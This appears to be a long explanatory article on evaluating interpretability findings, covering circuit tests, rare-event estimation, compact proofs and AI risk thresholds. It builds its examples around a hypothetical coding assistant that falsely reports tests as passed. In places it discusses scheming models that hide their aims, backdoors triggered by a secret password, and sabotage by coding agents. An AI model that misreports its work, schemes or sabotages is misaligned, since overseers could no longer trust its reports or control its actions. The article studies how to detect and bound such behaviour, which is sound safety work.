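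Shi and colleagues applied the three tests to six published circuits. The two that came from compiled programs behaved as an ideal circuit should. Researchers had found the other four in trained models. Of the two from toy models, the induction circuit passed the independence and minimality tests, and a circuit for writing code documentation passed only the minimality test. The two from GPT-2 Small failed all three tests. One chooses "Mary" over "John", and the other completes "The war lasted from the year 1973 to the year 19" with a later year. Shi and colleagues could remove about 20% of the connections from the name circuit, and about half from the year circuit, with little effect on faithfulness.

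A circuit can also pass because the test had too little data. The equivalence and independence tests assume that the circuit meets the ideal, so it passes unless the data contradict that assumption. If a hypothetical circuit beat the full model on 2 of 10 prompts, the p-value for equivalence would be about 0.18, and the circuit would pass. If it won on 40 of 200, the same proportion, it would fail decisively. Shi and colleagues did not measure how often these tests miss a real difference, so anyone who reports a pass should also report the number of prompts.

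### Why beating random circuits proves little

Shi and colleagues also tried a less strict test, which compares a circuit with random circuits built from paths that run from the model's input to its output. The "Mary" circuit, which had failed all three strict tests, was significantly more faithful than random circuits containing 90% of the full model. A circuit can therefore easily beat random ones even if it includes unnecessary connections and leaves out relevant information.

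Bayat Makou and colleagues used an even easier comparison. They extracted 75 circuits for a copying task from five models in Pythia, a family of open research models. In the task, the model sees five words followed by a sixth, then ten unrelated words, then the first five again, and has to produce the sixth. They compared each circuit with 100 sets of the same number of connections, chosen at random without regard to whether the connections joined up, and every circuit beat all 100.

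A route through a model works only if every connection along it is present. In the largest Pythia model, the circuits kept 2.8% of the connections on average. A random 2.8% would include every connection in a given three-connection route about once in 45,000 attempts. There are many possible routes, but most random sets will still contain very few that work. A circuit that recovered only 5% of the model's accuracy would therefore beat 100 random sets that recovered none.

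Bayat Makou and colleagues had much stronger evidence for their circuits. All but two of the 75 recovered at least 80% of the model's accuracy, and removing any of them reduced accuracy to almost zero. Their comparison with random sets rules out only that any set of that size would have done as well. For a harder comparison, a team can require the random circuits to connect the input to the output, as Shi and colleagues did, and then make them larger than the circuit under test.

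### False findings from searching many candidates

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and asked it to judge their emotions. A standard analysis found regions of its brain that seemed to respond. The researchers had tested so many regions, without correcting for the number of tests, that some appeared to respond by chance.

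*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) repeats the demonstration on BERT, an early language model, with random weights. The network had learned nothing, but some patterns in its activations on 300 sentences from film reviews correlated with whether the review was positive. Correcting for the number of patterns tested should remove these weak correlations. A probe on the same activations also predicted the reviews' sentiment with some success, which is harder to dismiss as luck. Even a random network responds differently to different words, so its activations can contain information about sentiment that it has never learned to use.

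The paper proposes running the same analysis on randomised networks and checking whether the real model does better. With 20 randomised copies, the smallest possible p-value is 1/21, or just under 5%. A completely random copy of the invented assistant would write gibberish instead of false passes, so the team would do better to randomise only some of the layers, which the paper also suggests. For a probe, the team could shuffle the labels. Neither comparison requires retraining the assistant.

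The number of candidates matters as much for circuits as for the salmon. Suppose the invented team tests 40 circuits that have nothing to do with false passes, and each has an independent 5% chance of passing by luck. The chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95⁴⁰, or about 87%. With the Bonferroni correction, each circuit would need a p-value of at most 0.05/40 = 0.00125. Twenty random comparisons can't produce a p-value that low, so the team would need at least 799 comparisons.

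The count of 40 should include the circuits the team discarded and every metric or ablation method it tried before choosing one. That count is hard to get right when an automatic method has compared thousands of connections. Testing on new prompts is a simpler safeguard. If the team chooses one circuit and one method before looking at the new prompts, luck in the search can't inflate the new score.

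### When new wording produces a different circuit

Testing on new prompts is a weaker check if they all resemble the old ones. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, also from June 2026, separates two reasons a search may find a different circuit the second time. One is resampling, where the new prompts have the same form but different words. The researchers drew four samples of 1,000 prompts from a set of about 10,000, ran the search on each, and measured how many connections the resulting circuits shared. Circuits found with a new way of scoring connections were at least as consistent across samples as those found with the standard method, and often more consistent.

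The other reason is that rephrasing a prompt can change the circuit found, and better scoring doesn't fix this. The study found a circuit for each of 1,000 prompts that test whether GPT-2 Small makes verbs agree with their subjects. The prompts used several sentence templates, which fell into two groups. Circuits overlapped substantially within each group but hardly at all between the groups. Training models to use fewer connections did not clearly solve the problem. Since people can phrase a task in countless ways, the study argues that finding a complete circuit for a task may be impossible.

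The invented team's provoking prompts all put the assistant under pressure. If most of them mention a late release, the team may have found a circuit for late releases, and testing 200 more such prompts would seem to support the team's original finding without revealing the problem. The held-out set should include kinds of pressure that the team did not use in the search, such as an impatient manager or a promise to a customer.

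### Several explanations for the same network

Several explanations can fit equally well even when data is unlimited and chance plays no part. Statisticians call a quantity identifiable if the available evidence could in principle determine a single value for it. To test whether circuit explanations are identifiable, Méloux and colleagues trained networks small enough to check exhaustively.

Méloux and colleagues studied a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each that computed "exclusive or", which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. They tried every possible circuit in the network and found 85 that did the task perfectly on their own. When they interpreted the neurons in each circuit as logic gates, such as AND and OR, they found an average of about 536 consistent interpretations per circuit, or more than 45,000 in total.

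Méloux and colleagues also worked in the other direction, starting from two algorithms for the same function. One checks that at least one input is 1 and that they are not both 1. The other checks that the first input is 1 and the second is not, or the reverse. The researchers searched for neurons that could represent the intermediate steps of each algorithm, and tested every match by changing the neurons and checking that the output changed as the algorithm predicted. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm, so a perfect score on a demanding causal test didn't settle which algorithm the network used.

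The problem grew with the size of the network. When Méloux and colleagues widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and no network had exactly one. Training a network on several logic functions at once reduced the number, so the problem may be smaller in models that use the same neurons for many tasks. In a larger network that told handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits. All of these networks are tiny compared with a language model, and Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that the problem might not carry over to larger models.

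According to *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, more data and better estimates of uncertainty don't by themselves make an unidentifiable explanation identifiable. The researcher needs new interventions for which the rival explanations predict different results. If none is available, the paper recommends reporting every explanation that fits. Choosing the simplest doesn't always help, because several may be equally simple.

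### Whether rival circuits share one mechanism

Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that it may not matter in practice if several explanations fit the same model. Physicists use two formulations of classical mechanics that describe the world differently but make the same predictions. A team might likewise accept any explanation that lets it predict and control the model.

Bayat Makou and colleagues reply more specifically that different circuits may be different samples of the same mechanism. They ran their copying task with words from four frequency bands, from rare to common, and with a mixture. Two circuits from different bands shared between 37% and 76% of their combined connections, depending on the model. Two circuits from the same band overlapped only 1 to 3 percentage points more, so most of the difference between circuits came from the search, not from the words.

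They then tested how these differences affected accuracy. Some connections appeared in only one band's circuits. Adding them to the connections common to every band improved accuracy on the other bands 81–97% as much as on their own band. In all but the smallest model, the connections that most bands shared recovered at least 99% of the circuits' accuracy. A smaller experiment on verb agreement gave similar results.

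A test that never finds a difference would also produce this pattern, so Bayat Makou and colleagues checked their test on a task with two real mechanisms. They trained small models to copy from the prompt after one cue and to answer from memory after another. Direct ablations confirmed that six of these models used different components for copying and recall, and the circuit tests detected the difference.

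The reply is strong for this task, but it doesn't fully resolve the problem that Méloux and colleagues found. Their rival explanations included different algorithms, while Bayat Makou and colleagues showed mainly that different sets of connections can support the same copying. The latter study also didn't test for specialisation at particular token positions or among features inside a component. Circuits that share a mechanism can also differ in how well they work on other words. In the largest model, circuits from rarer words were 92% accurate on more common words, but circuits from more common words were only 72% accurate on rarer ones.

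The same distinction applies to the verb-agreement templates. When two groups of circuits barely overlap, that is a warning, but it does not prove that the model has two mechanisms. Running each group's circuits on the other group's prompts tests this directly. If the invented team finds two circuits for false passes, it should test them the same way. If both circuits work on all the prompts, either may be good enough for a warning system, but a repair would have to deal with both.

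### A short procedure

1. Choose at least two ablation methods that fit the claim, before looking at any scores. Report the result for each, and say so if the circuit meets the cutoff with only one.
2. Compare the circuit with random circuits that connect the input to the output, both at the same size and larger. Run the same search on a partly randomised copy of the model to see what it finds when there is little to find.
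3. Repeat the search on several samples of prompts, and keep the connections that appear in most of the runs. If the circuits differ, test each on the other's prompts.
4. Count every candidate and every method tried, and correct the p-values for that number.
5. Test the final circuit on prompts that played no part in the search, including new wordings. Examine the worst results as well as the average, since, as uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation*, found, the "Mary" and code-documentation circuits can behave differently from the full model even on ordinary examples of their tasks.
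6. Report an interval for the score and compare its lower end with the cutoff.

The last step can change the decision. In the invented case, the circuit's logit difference averages 0.7 below the full model's. If this gap has a standard deviation of 1.5 across the 200 prompts, the 95% interval for the average gap is about 0.7 ± 0.2. Dividing the gap by 3.5, the distance between the full model and the baseline, and subtracting the result from 100% gives a faithfulness between about 74% and 86%. For the lower end to reach 80%, the circuit would have to score about 86%.

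This interval treats the prompts as independent. If the team wrote 20 variations on each of ten situations, the true uncertainty is probably larger, and the team should resample whole situations instead of single prompts to calculate the interval. The interval also accounts only for the choice of prompts, not the choice of method. If the score is 80% with average activations and 71% with activations from single sessions, the team should report both intervals and stop claiming that the circuit meets the cutoff.

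## Allowing for rare behaviour that an average score hides

The interval around the invented circuit's score applies only to the kind of prompt the team tested. False passes in ordinary sessions might occur when the assistant loses track of long logs, through a second pathway that the provoking prompts never activate. If so, the team's circuit could score 100% on every test prompt and explain none of the false passes that users see.

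### How little a rare failure moves an average

The team could test the circuit on ordinary sessions too. But if 1 session in 100,000 contains a false pass, the chance that a sample of 10,000 contains at least one is

1 − (1 − 0.00001)^10,000 ≈ 9.5%.

About nine times in ten, the team would test 10,000 sessions and never encounter the behaviour.

Even if a sample is large enough to contain a false pass, the average score may not reveal it. Suppose that in one such session the assistant gives "passed" a probability of 90%, while the team's explanation, which lacks the second pathway, gives it 0.6%. The explanation's loss on that word is higher by ln(0.90/0.006), or about 5 nats (the unit of loss when using natural logarithms). Anyone who looked at that session would notice the error. But if the explanation is perfect in the other 99,999 sessions, the error adds only 0.00005 nats to the average.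 With the losses from the earlier dictionary example, 2.0 for the original model and 12.0 for the ablated one, the explanation would still recover 99.9995% of the loss.

The same limit applies to any score between 0 and 1 that the team averages over sessions. A complete failure in 1 in 100,000 sessions can lower the average by at most 0.001 percentage points, so only a cutoff above 99.999% could catch it. The team would also need hundreds of thousands of sessions to tell whether the explanation met such a cutoff.

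If the team only wants to know how often false passes happen, it can count them without studying the mechanism. When the true rate is 1 in 100,000, the chance of seeing no false passes in n sessions is about e^(−n/100,000), which falls to 5% at roughly 300,000 sessions. If the team sees none in that many sessions, it can say with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1 in 100,000. If it sees one, it needs about 474,000 sessions in total. For a rate of 1 in a billion, it would need about three billion sessions without a false pass.

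Counting is fairly easy for this assistant, because a script can compare each report with the test log, and a service with a million sessions a day reaches 300,000 in about seven hours. Before release there are no user sessions to count, and there may be no script that can recognise behaviour like subtle sabotage. Once the assistant is in use, the company can also collect the ten or so false passes a day and run the circuit on them. That would reveal the second pathway much sooner than raising the cutoff for the average score.

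The team needs far fewer sessions if it suspects what triggers the behaviour. Suppose long logs occur in 1 session in 1,000, and the assistant reports a false pass in 1% of those. A sample of 300 sessions with long logs then has a 95% chance of containing a false pass. The rate also depends on who uses the assistant, since a customer whose logs are all long would get a false pass in 1% of sessions. The team should report a separate score for each kind of session it has reason to worry about, although this won't help with triggers nobody has thought of.

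### The argument for explaining 99% or more

A scientist can learn a lot from an explanation that covers half of a behaviour. In *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?* (2023), a written dialogue between sceptics and defenders of the field, ryan_greenblatt, Nanda and colleagues disagree about whether such an explanation is enough for safety work.

The sceptical argument starts from the weakness in loss recovered already seen with GPT-4's feature dictionary. By that measure, even GPT-2 Small is most of the way to GPT-4's performance. A rough estimate in *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?* is that an explanation recovering less than 98% of GPT-4's performance on web text leaves a model no better than GPT-3.5. If the dangerous abilities are ones that GPT-3.5 lacks, a 90% explanation may cover only things that were never a safety concern. The sceptical side proposed a threshold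 of about 99% for large models, and said the standard might have to be more like "many nines of reliability". The participant who gave the 98% estimate said it needed double-checking, and the one who proposed 99% called the calculation napkin math.

Existing explanations were far below that level. The participants guessed that replacing induction heads with code that performs strict induction would recover 10–20% of the loss those heads account for. This is consistent with the evidence that the heads perform induction, but it suggests that they also do much else in larger models. For the attention head that suppresses repetition, the 77% figure fell to 30–40% under a more specific account of how the head decides what to attend to.

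Geiger and colleagues similarly remark that some input domains may need perfect faithfulness. Requiring this for particular kinds of input suits the long-log case better than requiring a high average, because an explanation could recover 99% or even 99.99% of the loss on web text and still omit the second pathway. The 99% threshold is meant to cover the abilities that distinguish a strong model from a weaker one. A behaviour that occurs once in 100,000 sessions needs either a threshold much closer to 100% or a separate test.

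One of the defenders' replies was that much of the safety-relevant difference between GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 comes from a few crucial places where only GPT-4 gets the answer right, so researchers could study those places instead of trying to explain 99% of everything. The evidence for this claim came from much smaller models. If the claim also holds for large ones, that is a good reason to choose the test inputs carefully, but it makes the overall average an even worse guide.

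Another reply was that some of the missing performance may come from clumsy ablation rather than from an overlooked mechanism. Miller and colleagues later showed that this can happen. But researchers can't tell from a low score alone which explanation is right, and the sceptics saw no reason to assume the favourable one. The defender who made this reply agreed that it would be very bad if the unexplained 50% included a different algorithm.

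The participants also discussed ways to use a less complete explanation. Researchers might explain only the components that matter for safety, but those may be hard to understand without the rest. They might also choose tasks on which one model performs much better than another. For example, GPT-4 solved about 50% of a set of interview-level programming problems and GPT-3.5 about 20%, so an explanation good enough to solve 40% would have to include knowledge found only in the stronger model. The sceptics expected finding such an explanation to be about as hard as explaining 98% on web text.

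In the comments, johnswentworth called "Ryan's 99% number" a reasonable everyday heuristic, but thought researchers could reach it without a complete explanation. They could look for a small set of variables that almost fully determines some other part of the computation, and so rule out other influences on that part. Rohin Shah replied that circuit research already tries to do this, but that researchers don't reach 99%, even on pieces of behaviour, while keeping the circuit meaningfully sparse.

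The two sides were closer on claims that a dangerous property is absent from a model. A defender thought that listing all of a model's features to rule out a deceptive one would require an explanation something like 99.9% complete. A sceptic doubted that even a complete explanation would be enough, because parts that each look harmless could combine to produce scheming, where a model hides its aims from its developers. The sceptic also thought interpretability was unlikely ever to justify more than a tenfold update against scheming. Such an update would reduce a 10% probability of scheming to about 1.1%, which would be useful but would not rule it out. Strong evidence that a model is deceptive could be much easier to get, since a partial explanation might lead researchers to an input that makes the model misbehave.

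### Estimating a probability too small to sample

Researchers can deal with rare behaviour directly by estimating its probability without waiting for it to happen. Wu and Hilton (2024) tried this in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, using three small language models with one, two and four layers. They defined eight kinds of random input, such as strings of hexadecimal characters or fragments of Python code, and estimated how often a model's most likely next token would be a particular rare one.

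To measure the true probabilities, they ran each model on about 4.3 billion (2^32) random inputs of each type. They then chose 256 tokens for each combination of model and input type, whose probabilities fell between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion. Each estimation method got only 65,536 (2^16) runs, so plain sampling would usually have missed the token.

Two of their methods use importance sampling, which works like the targeted test on long logs. The researcher draws inputs from a distribution q that makes the behaviour more common than it is under the ordinary distribution p, then corrects for the difference:

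Pr(behaviour) = average over inputs x drawn from q of [ p(x)/q(x) if the behaviour occurs, 0 otherwise ].

If the invented team tests only sessions with long logs, those sessions appear 1,000 times as often as in ordinary use, so the team weights each false pass by 1/1,000. If 1% of the tested sessions are false passes, the estimated overall rate is 1 in 100,000, provided that false passes occur only with long logs. Wu and Hilton didn't know the triggers in advance, so they used the model's gradients, which indicate how changing the input would affect the target token's logit. One of their methods raises the probability of sampling tokens that favour the target, treating each position separately. The other changes an input one token at a time in a guided random walk, so it can find combinations of tokens that matter only together. The first method worked better on smaller models and the second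 on larger ones.

Both methods have to find at least one input that produces the behaviour. If the search fails, the estimate is zero, which could easily give false reassurance. Wu and Hilton therefore also tried to estimate the probability from activations without finding an example. Their main method of this kind takes the activations just before the last layer and splits each into the part along a chosen direction and the rest. It then combines the first part from every sample with the second part from every other sample and counts how many combinations would produce the target token. From 65,536 real samples, this gives about 4.3 billion synthetic ones.

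For example, suppose a false pass requires two conditions inside the assistant, each of which occurs in 1 session in 316. A sample of 10,000 sessions would contain about 32 examples of each condition, but probably no session with both. If the conditions are independent, both occur in about 1 session in 100,000, which is the product of the two rates. If they tend to occur together, this estimate is too low.

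Wu and Hilton scored each estimate with a loss that depends only on the ratio of the true probability to the estimated one:

loss = p_true/p_estimate − ln(p_true/p_estimate) − 1.

The loss is about 6.7 for an estimate ten times too low, but only about 1.4 for one ten times too high. Both importance-sampling methods did better than the method that recombines activations. That method did better than a simple bell-curve fit, which was barely better than guessing the same number for every token. So searching for examples worked better than the method that relied most on the model's internals, at least on these small models.

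Wu and Hilton still thought methods based on activations were worth pursuing, because search can fail completely. Their example was a model that outputs a cryptographic hash of its input. Finding an input that produces a particular hash is infeasible, but estimating the probability of that hash is easy, because the outputs behave as if random. Search would fail in the same way on a model that misbehaves only when its input contains a secret password.

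In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) point out a flaw in the comparison. The loss is undefined when an estimate is zero, and many estimates were zero. Wu and Hilton dealt with this by using the true probabilities to fit a correction to each method's outputs, but someone who needs the estimate in practice doesn't have those probabilities.

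Parulekar and Liu replaced the loss with one that stays finite at zero and has a setting for how much more to penalise underestimates than overestimates. They also introduced a method that works on activations in stages. It starts with typical activations, keeps those closest to producing the target token, makes varied copies of them, and repeats. Five stages that each keep one in ten would correspond to a probability of 1 in 100,000. The copies have to stay realistic, so the method needs an assumption about how activations are distributed. Some severe underestimates came from getting the rare extremes of that distribution wrong.

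When overestimates and underestimates counted about equally, the new method did better than recombining activations on the one-layer and four-layer models, and about as well on the two-layer model. When underestimates counted much more, recombining activations did better because it tends to estimate too high. The choice between them therefore depends on how bad it would be to miss a case.

Nearly two years after the first study, these methods still had results only for models with at most four layers. Both studies also predict a single token from inputs whose tokens are chosen independently, whereas a false pass in a real session depends on code, logs and instructions that fit together. Parulekar and Liu describe a 2026 method by Angell and colleagues that handles complete answers. It alters a model's activations to make harmful answers more common, then reweights the results to estimate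 how often the unaltered model would give one. It needed far fewer samples than plain sampling, but it estimates the risk for one fixed prompt at a time, so someone still has to choose the right prompts.

### Proving a minimum level of accuracy

An estimate can be wrong, so some researchers have tried to turn explanations into proofs. For *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), Gross, Agrawal and colleagues trained 151 one-layer models to read four numbers from 0 to 63 and output the largest. There are only about 16.8 million possible inputs, so a computer can check them all, and on average the models got 99.92% right. The researchers wanted to use an understanding of how the models work to prove a lower limit on accuracy with much less computation than checking every input.

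A single attention head attends most to the largest number and copies it to the output. Increasing a number by one multiplies the attention it receives by about 3.4. Everything else in the model is small, but a proof can't rest on the assumption that small terms are harmless. Gross and colleagues therefore set the unexplained parts to whatever values would hurt performance most, which is a much stricter version of the usual ablation test.

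Their shorter proofs needed more understanding of the mechanism, and they guaranteed less.

| What the proof does | Approximate number of operations | Average accuracy it guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Checks every input | 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| Checks only simpler inputs with at most three different numbers, which determine the rest | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Uses the whole account of the mechanism | 2 million | 70.2% |
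| Does the same without a technique for adding unequal error terms | 2 million | 34.9% |
| Approximates the path around the attention head, with a crude limit on the error | 2 million | 0.0003% |

The last guarantee is useless, even though the models it covers are almost always right. Gross and colleagues tried 102 proof strategies in all. Among proofs that simplified the attention step in the same way, the guarantee was higher for models that the simplification described more accurately. Researchers can therefore also use a proof to measure how good an explanation is, and they can't inflate the result by choosing a convenient ablation method.

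These proofs put a lower bound on the model's average accuracy over all inputs. People often call such proofs worst-case guarantees, but these assume the worst case only for the unexplained parts of the model. A guarantee of 95.3% leaves room for about 790,000 wrong answers among the 16.8 million inputs, and those could include every input that anyone cares about. To exclude a failure that occurs once in 100,000 inputs, the proof would have to guarantee more than 99.999%. The method allows other scores and other distributions of inputs, so a researcher could try to prove a bound for a dangerous subset alone. For the invented assistant, this would require formal definitions of a long-log session and a false report, and a proof about a vastly larger model.

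The main obstacle to applying this to larger models is that worst-case errors multiply. When Gross and colleagues simplified several of the model's matrices separately, each error was small, but the worst-case combined error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual one. This happened in a single layer. If each of 20 layers could at worst double the error, the worst-case error would be about a million times the original, even if the errors mostly cancelled out in practice. Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short explanation of why they cancel. Their models also lacked the MLPs and normalisation steps that ordinary language models have.

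*Evaluating Explanations* (2025), a philosophical study of what makes an interpretability explanation good, lists two later papers that use compact proofs, Wu et al. (2024) and Jaburi et al. (2025). It recommends compact proofs mainly for evaluating explanations that researchers have found by other means.

Gross and colleagues suggest assuming a typical case instead of the worst case, treating errors as unrelated unless there is evidence that they reinforce each other. Wu and Hilton's method of recombining activations rests on the same idea, and both studies cite 2022 work by Christiano and colleagues on presuming independence. Assuming a typical case would make the error limits grow more slowly, but the result would no longer be a guarantee. It would also be least reliable where parts of the model work together in a way nobody has noticed, as they would if the model had a hidden trigger.

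## Working back from the risk that is tolerated

Older safety industries often decide how much harm to accept, then calculate how well each safeguard must work to stay within that limit. A company could set the required performance of a detector built on an interpretability finding in the same way. The company can estimate how often its assistant misbehaves and how much an explanation leaves out, but neither estimate determines how good a safeguard has to be.

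### How safety industries define acceptable risk

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) defines risk as the combination of likelihood and severity. Likelihood is the probability of a harmful event, which people estimate from past incidents, models or expert judgement. Severity is the size of the harm, such as the number of deaths or the amount of money lost.

Acceptance criteria are the conditions under which an organisation accepts a risk. One kind is a risk threshold, which limits the likelihood of harm of a given severity and so expresses a risk tolerance directly. Another is "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP), which requires an organisation to keep reducing a risk until the cost of reducing it further would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit.

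Many industries combine fixed risk limits with a duty to reduce risk. According to Koessler and colleagues, the British nuclear industry treats a risk of death to a member of the public as unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 per year of a plant's operation, and as broadly acceptable below 1 in a million. Between these limits, the operator has to make the risk as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP). Supporters of ALARP say it keeps organisations improving, while critics say it is vague and can stifle innovation.

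### The miss rate that a tolerance permits

Suppose the company that makes the invented coding assistant sells it to makers of medical devices, whose programmers run ten million sessions a year. If 1 session in 100,000 produces a false report, they get 100 false reports a year. A detector checks every report, and someone reruns the tests whenever it flags one. One in ten false reports would cause serious harm if the detector missed it, and the decision-maker tolerates an average of one such harm a year.

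With no detector, there would be ten harms a year, so the detector can miss at most one false report in ten:

permitted miss rate = tolerated harms ÷ (sessions × false reports per session × harms per missed report)

= 1 ÷ (10,000,000 × 1/100,000 × 1/10) = 10%.

The result changes in proportion to the frequency of false reports.

| Frequency of false reports | False reports a year | Serious harms a year with no detector | Permitted miss rate |
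|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 sessions | 10 | 1 | 100% (no detector needed) |
| 1 in 100,000 | 100 | 10 | 10% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1,000 | 100 | 1% |

A detector that misses 5% of false reports is good enough in the second row but allows five times the tolerated harm in the third.

Frequency is often the least certain number in the calculation. If the company finds three false reports in 300,000 sessions, its best estimate is 1 in 100,000, but the 95% interval runs from about 0.2 to 2.9 in 100,000. The permitted miss rate could be anywhere from 48% at the low end of that interval to 3% at the high end. A cautious company would use the high end and require a miss rate of no more than 3%. Before release, the company may have no natural cases to count, and the frequency can change when the model, its instructions or its users change.

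The tolerance also needs to be defined as a limit on either the average number of serious harms per year or the number in any one year. If serious harms occur independently at an average of one a year, there is about a 26% chance of two or more in any given year. A decision-maker who wants a 95% chance of no more than one would have to reduce the average to about 0.36 a year, which lowers the permitted miss rate to 3.6%.

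The formula also assumes that the detector is equally likely to miss harmful and harmless false reports. Suppose it catches 90 of the 100 but misses five of the ten that cause harm, perhaps because the most complicated software produces logs that confuse both the detector and the programmers. The miss rate would be 10%, but five serious harms would occur each year. The company should therefore measure the miss rate separately for the uses where an error would do the most damage.

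Under ALARP, the permitted miss rate is the worst performance the company can accept, and meeting it would not be enough. If a second check could halve the miss rate to 5%, it would prevent one serious harm every two years, and the company would have to add it unless the cost was grossly disproportionate to that benefit.

### The case for and against numerical limits

Koessler and colleagues argue for risk thresholds mainly because they concern harm to society directly. The computing power used to train a model and the abilities it shows in tests are only proxies for that harm. A common unit, such as expected deaths, also helps a company divide its safety budget sensibly between different dangers. They concede that risk estimates could do this without a threshold, but a threshold makes it more likely that someone acts on the estimates.

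A limit set in advance also stops a company from seeing a risk estimate and then deciding that the risk is acceptable. Researchers fix an explanation cutoff before seeing the score for the same reason. A risk threshold doesn't prescribe a method, so companies are free to find better ones, which is especially useful in interpretability because the measures are still changing. A rule requiring circuits with 80% faithfulness would tie companies to one disputed score, whereas a limit on harm would let them use a circuit, a probe or a simple script that compares reports with test logs. But the regulator would then have to check each company's risk estimate, which takes much more work and expertise than checking a score.

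The main argument against thresholds is that nobody can yet estimate the risks of advanced AI reliably. There are few past incidents to learn from, the worst outcomes are rare, and people poorly understand how these systems work and why they fail. General-purpose models also have too many uses for a developer to foresee every consequence, so a regulator would have to specify which harms count.

Thresholds also give companies a reason to produce low risk estimates. For example, if the invented company's detector misses 30% of false reports, the company can meet the tolerance without improving the detector by claiming that only one missed report in thirty causes harm. Koessler and colleagues suggest using outside assessors, or splitting a chain of events into steps and asking a different assessor about each, so that no single person can control the final estimate.

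Finally, people disagree about how much harm to accept. Regulators in several industries limit an individual's risk of death to about 1 in a million a year, often because they copied one another. Limits for large accidents vary much more. In a survey that Koessler and colleagues cite, the acceptable yearly likelihood of an accident that kills 1,000 people ranged from 1 in a million, in British rules on transporting dangerous substances, to 1 in 100 billion, in Swiss rules for fixed installations and tunnels. These rules cover different activities, but a 100,000-fold difference in tolerated risk is still far larger than most disagreements about a detector's accuracy. Koessler and colleagues argue that companies already make these judgements, without stating them, whenever they release a model.

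They conclude that companies should define risk thresholds and use them to help set capability thresholds, which are levels of ability that trigger extra safety measures. Companies should then rely mainly on the capability thresholds, because abilities are easier to measure than risk. Until risk estimates improve, risk thresholds should inform decisions but not determine them.

This is sensible for dangers without precedent. The false reports are easier because the company can count them and follow up the consequences, but a script can catch many such failures without interpretability. For subtle sabotage, where evidence from inside the model would be most valuable, the estimated frequency may be little more than a guess, and a miss rate calculated from it would be no more reliable.

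### What the EU Code and developers' frameworks require

The European Union's rules come closest to Koessler and colleagues' recommendation. In *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the European Commission describes the code as a voluntary way for companies to show that they comply with the AI Act. Signatories include Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI has signed only the safety and security chapter, which applies to the few providers whose models are advanced enough to pose what the law calls systemic risk.

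The safety chapter of *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) requires a company to estimate the probability and severity of each systemic risk, though the company may use words such as "moderate" instead of numbers. The company must also define acceptance criteria. For the main listed dangers, which include loss of control and help with biological weapons, these criteria must be measurable tiers based on the model's capabilities, with at least one tier above the model's current level.

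The company applies its criteria with a safety margin that must allow for errors in the assessment, later improvements in the model's abilities and safeguard failures. It may proceed only if it finds the risks acceptable. It must then send the EU's AI Office a justification that includes the margin and the foreseeable conditions under which the justification would no longer hold. For the invented company, one such condition would be more frequent false reports. It could build in a margin by using the high end of the interval.

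These measures don't specify how much risk is acceptable. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, points out that providers set the level themselves, but must do so in advance so that they can't adjust it when a release decision approaches. The measures on risk estimation and acceptance don't set a required score for interpretability either. A company could add one voluntarily, because the tiers may include "other suitable metrics" alongside capabilities, and the chapter lists a lack of explainability among the possible sources of risk.

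Koessler and colleagues found in 2024 that the published policies of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind also used capability thresholds. OpenAI called its thresholds "risk thresholds" but did not define them by the likelihood and severity of harm. The companies mostly considered whether a capability could cause large-scale harm, and gave less attention to how likely that was.

*Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) cites version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy, from February 2026, which still has a capability threshold, for "high-stakes sabotage opportunities". State laws in California and New York require developers to publish a plan for managing risk and follow it, but set no minimum standard for the plan. The guide's own list of indicators includes interpretability results as evidence about whether a model has a motive to misbehave,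 along with tests that tempt it to do so and logs of past misbehaviour. The list doesn't give a score that would count as reassuring.

None of these accounts describes a framework that derives a required interpretability score from a tolerated level of harm. Companies revise their frameworks often, so such a framework may exist, but deriving scores this way isn't yet an established practice that the invented company could copy.

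### Dividing a tolerance among several safeguards

A company with several safeguards has to show how they keep the total risk within the tolerance, which it can do in a safety case. AISI, the British government's AI safety institute, expects such a case to combine experiments, mathematical arguments, evidence that a motivated team of attackers failed to defeat the safeguards, and facts about how people will use the system. In 2024, AISI thought nobody could yet write full safety cases for models much more advanced than those of the time, so it planned to sketch parts of such cases.

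*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) drafts a safety case that works back from a tolerated level of risk. A fictional company, RobotCorp, makes robots that work alongside people and wants a coding agent based on Google's Gemini 2.5 to write some of the software. The case starts from the claim that the agent has less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing unacceptable harm over three months. Unacceptable harm means any death, more than one casualty or a loss above $10 million.

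The team divides this chance equally between harms that involve human malice and harms that don't, allowing 1 in 20,000 for each. It then divides the share for harms without malice equally between mistakes and scheming by the agent, which leaves 1 in 40,000 for scheming. Barrett and colleagues assign all of that to harm through the robots' software, although the agent might also cause harm by acting directly on the company's systems. They acknowledge that they have not yet divided the allowance between these two routes.

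RobotCorp is supposed to use the allowance to calculate a required detection rate, the share of deliberately planted harmful code changes that its checks must stop before the code enters the product. The draft gives no value for this rate. To calculate one, the company would need to know how likely the agent is to attempt sabotage, and nobody knows that. As a hypothetical example, if there were a 1 in 100 chance of an attempt that would cause unacceptable harm unless caught, the checks could miss at most 1 in 400 such attempts, so the required rate would be 99.75%. If the chance were 1 in 1,000, a rate of 97.5% would be enough.

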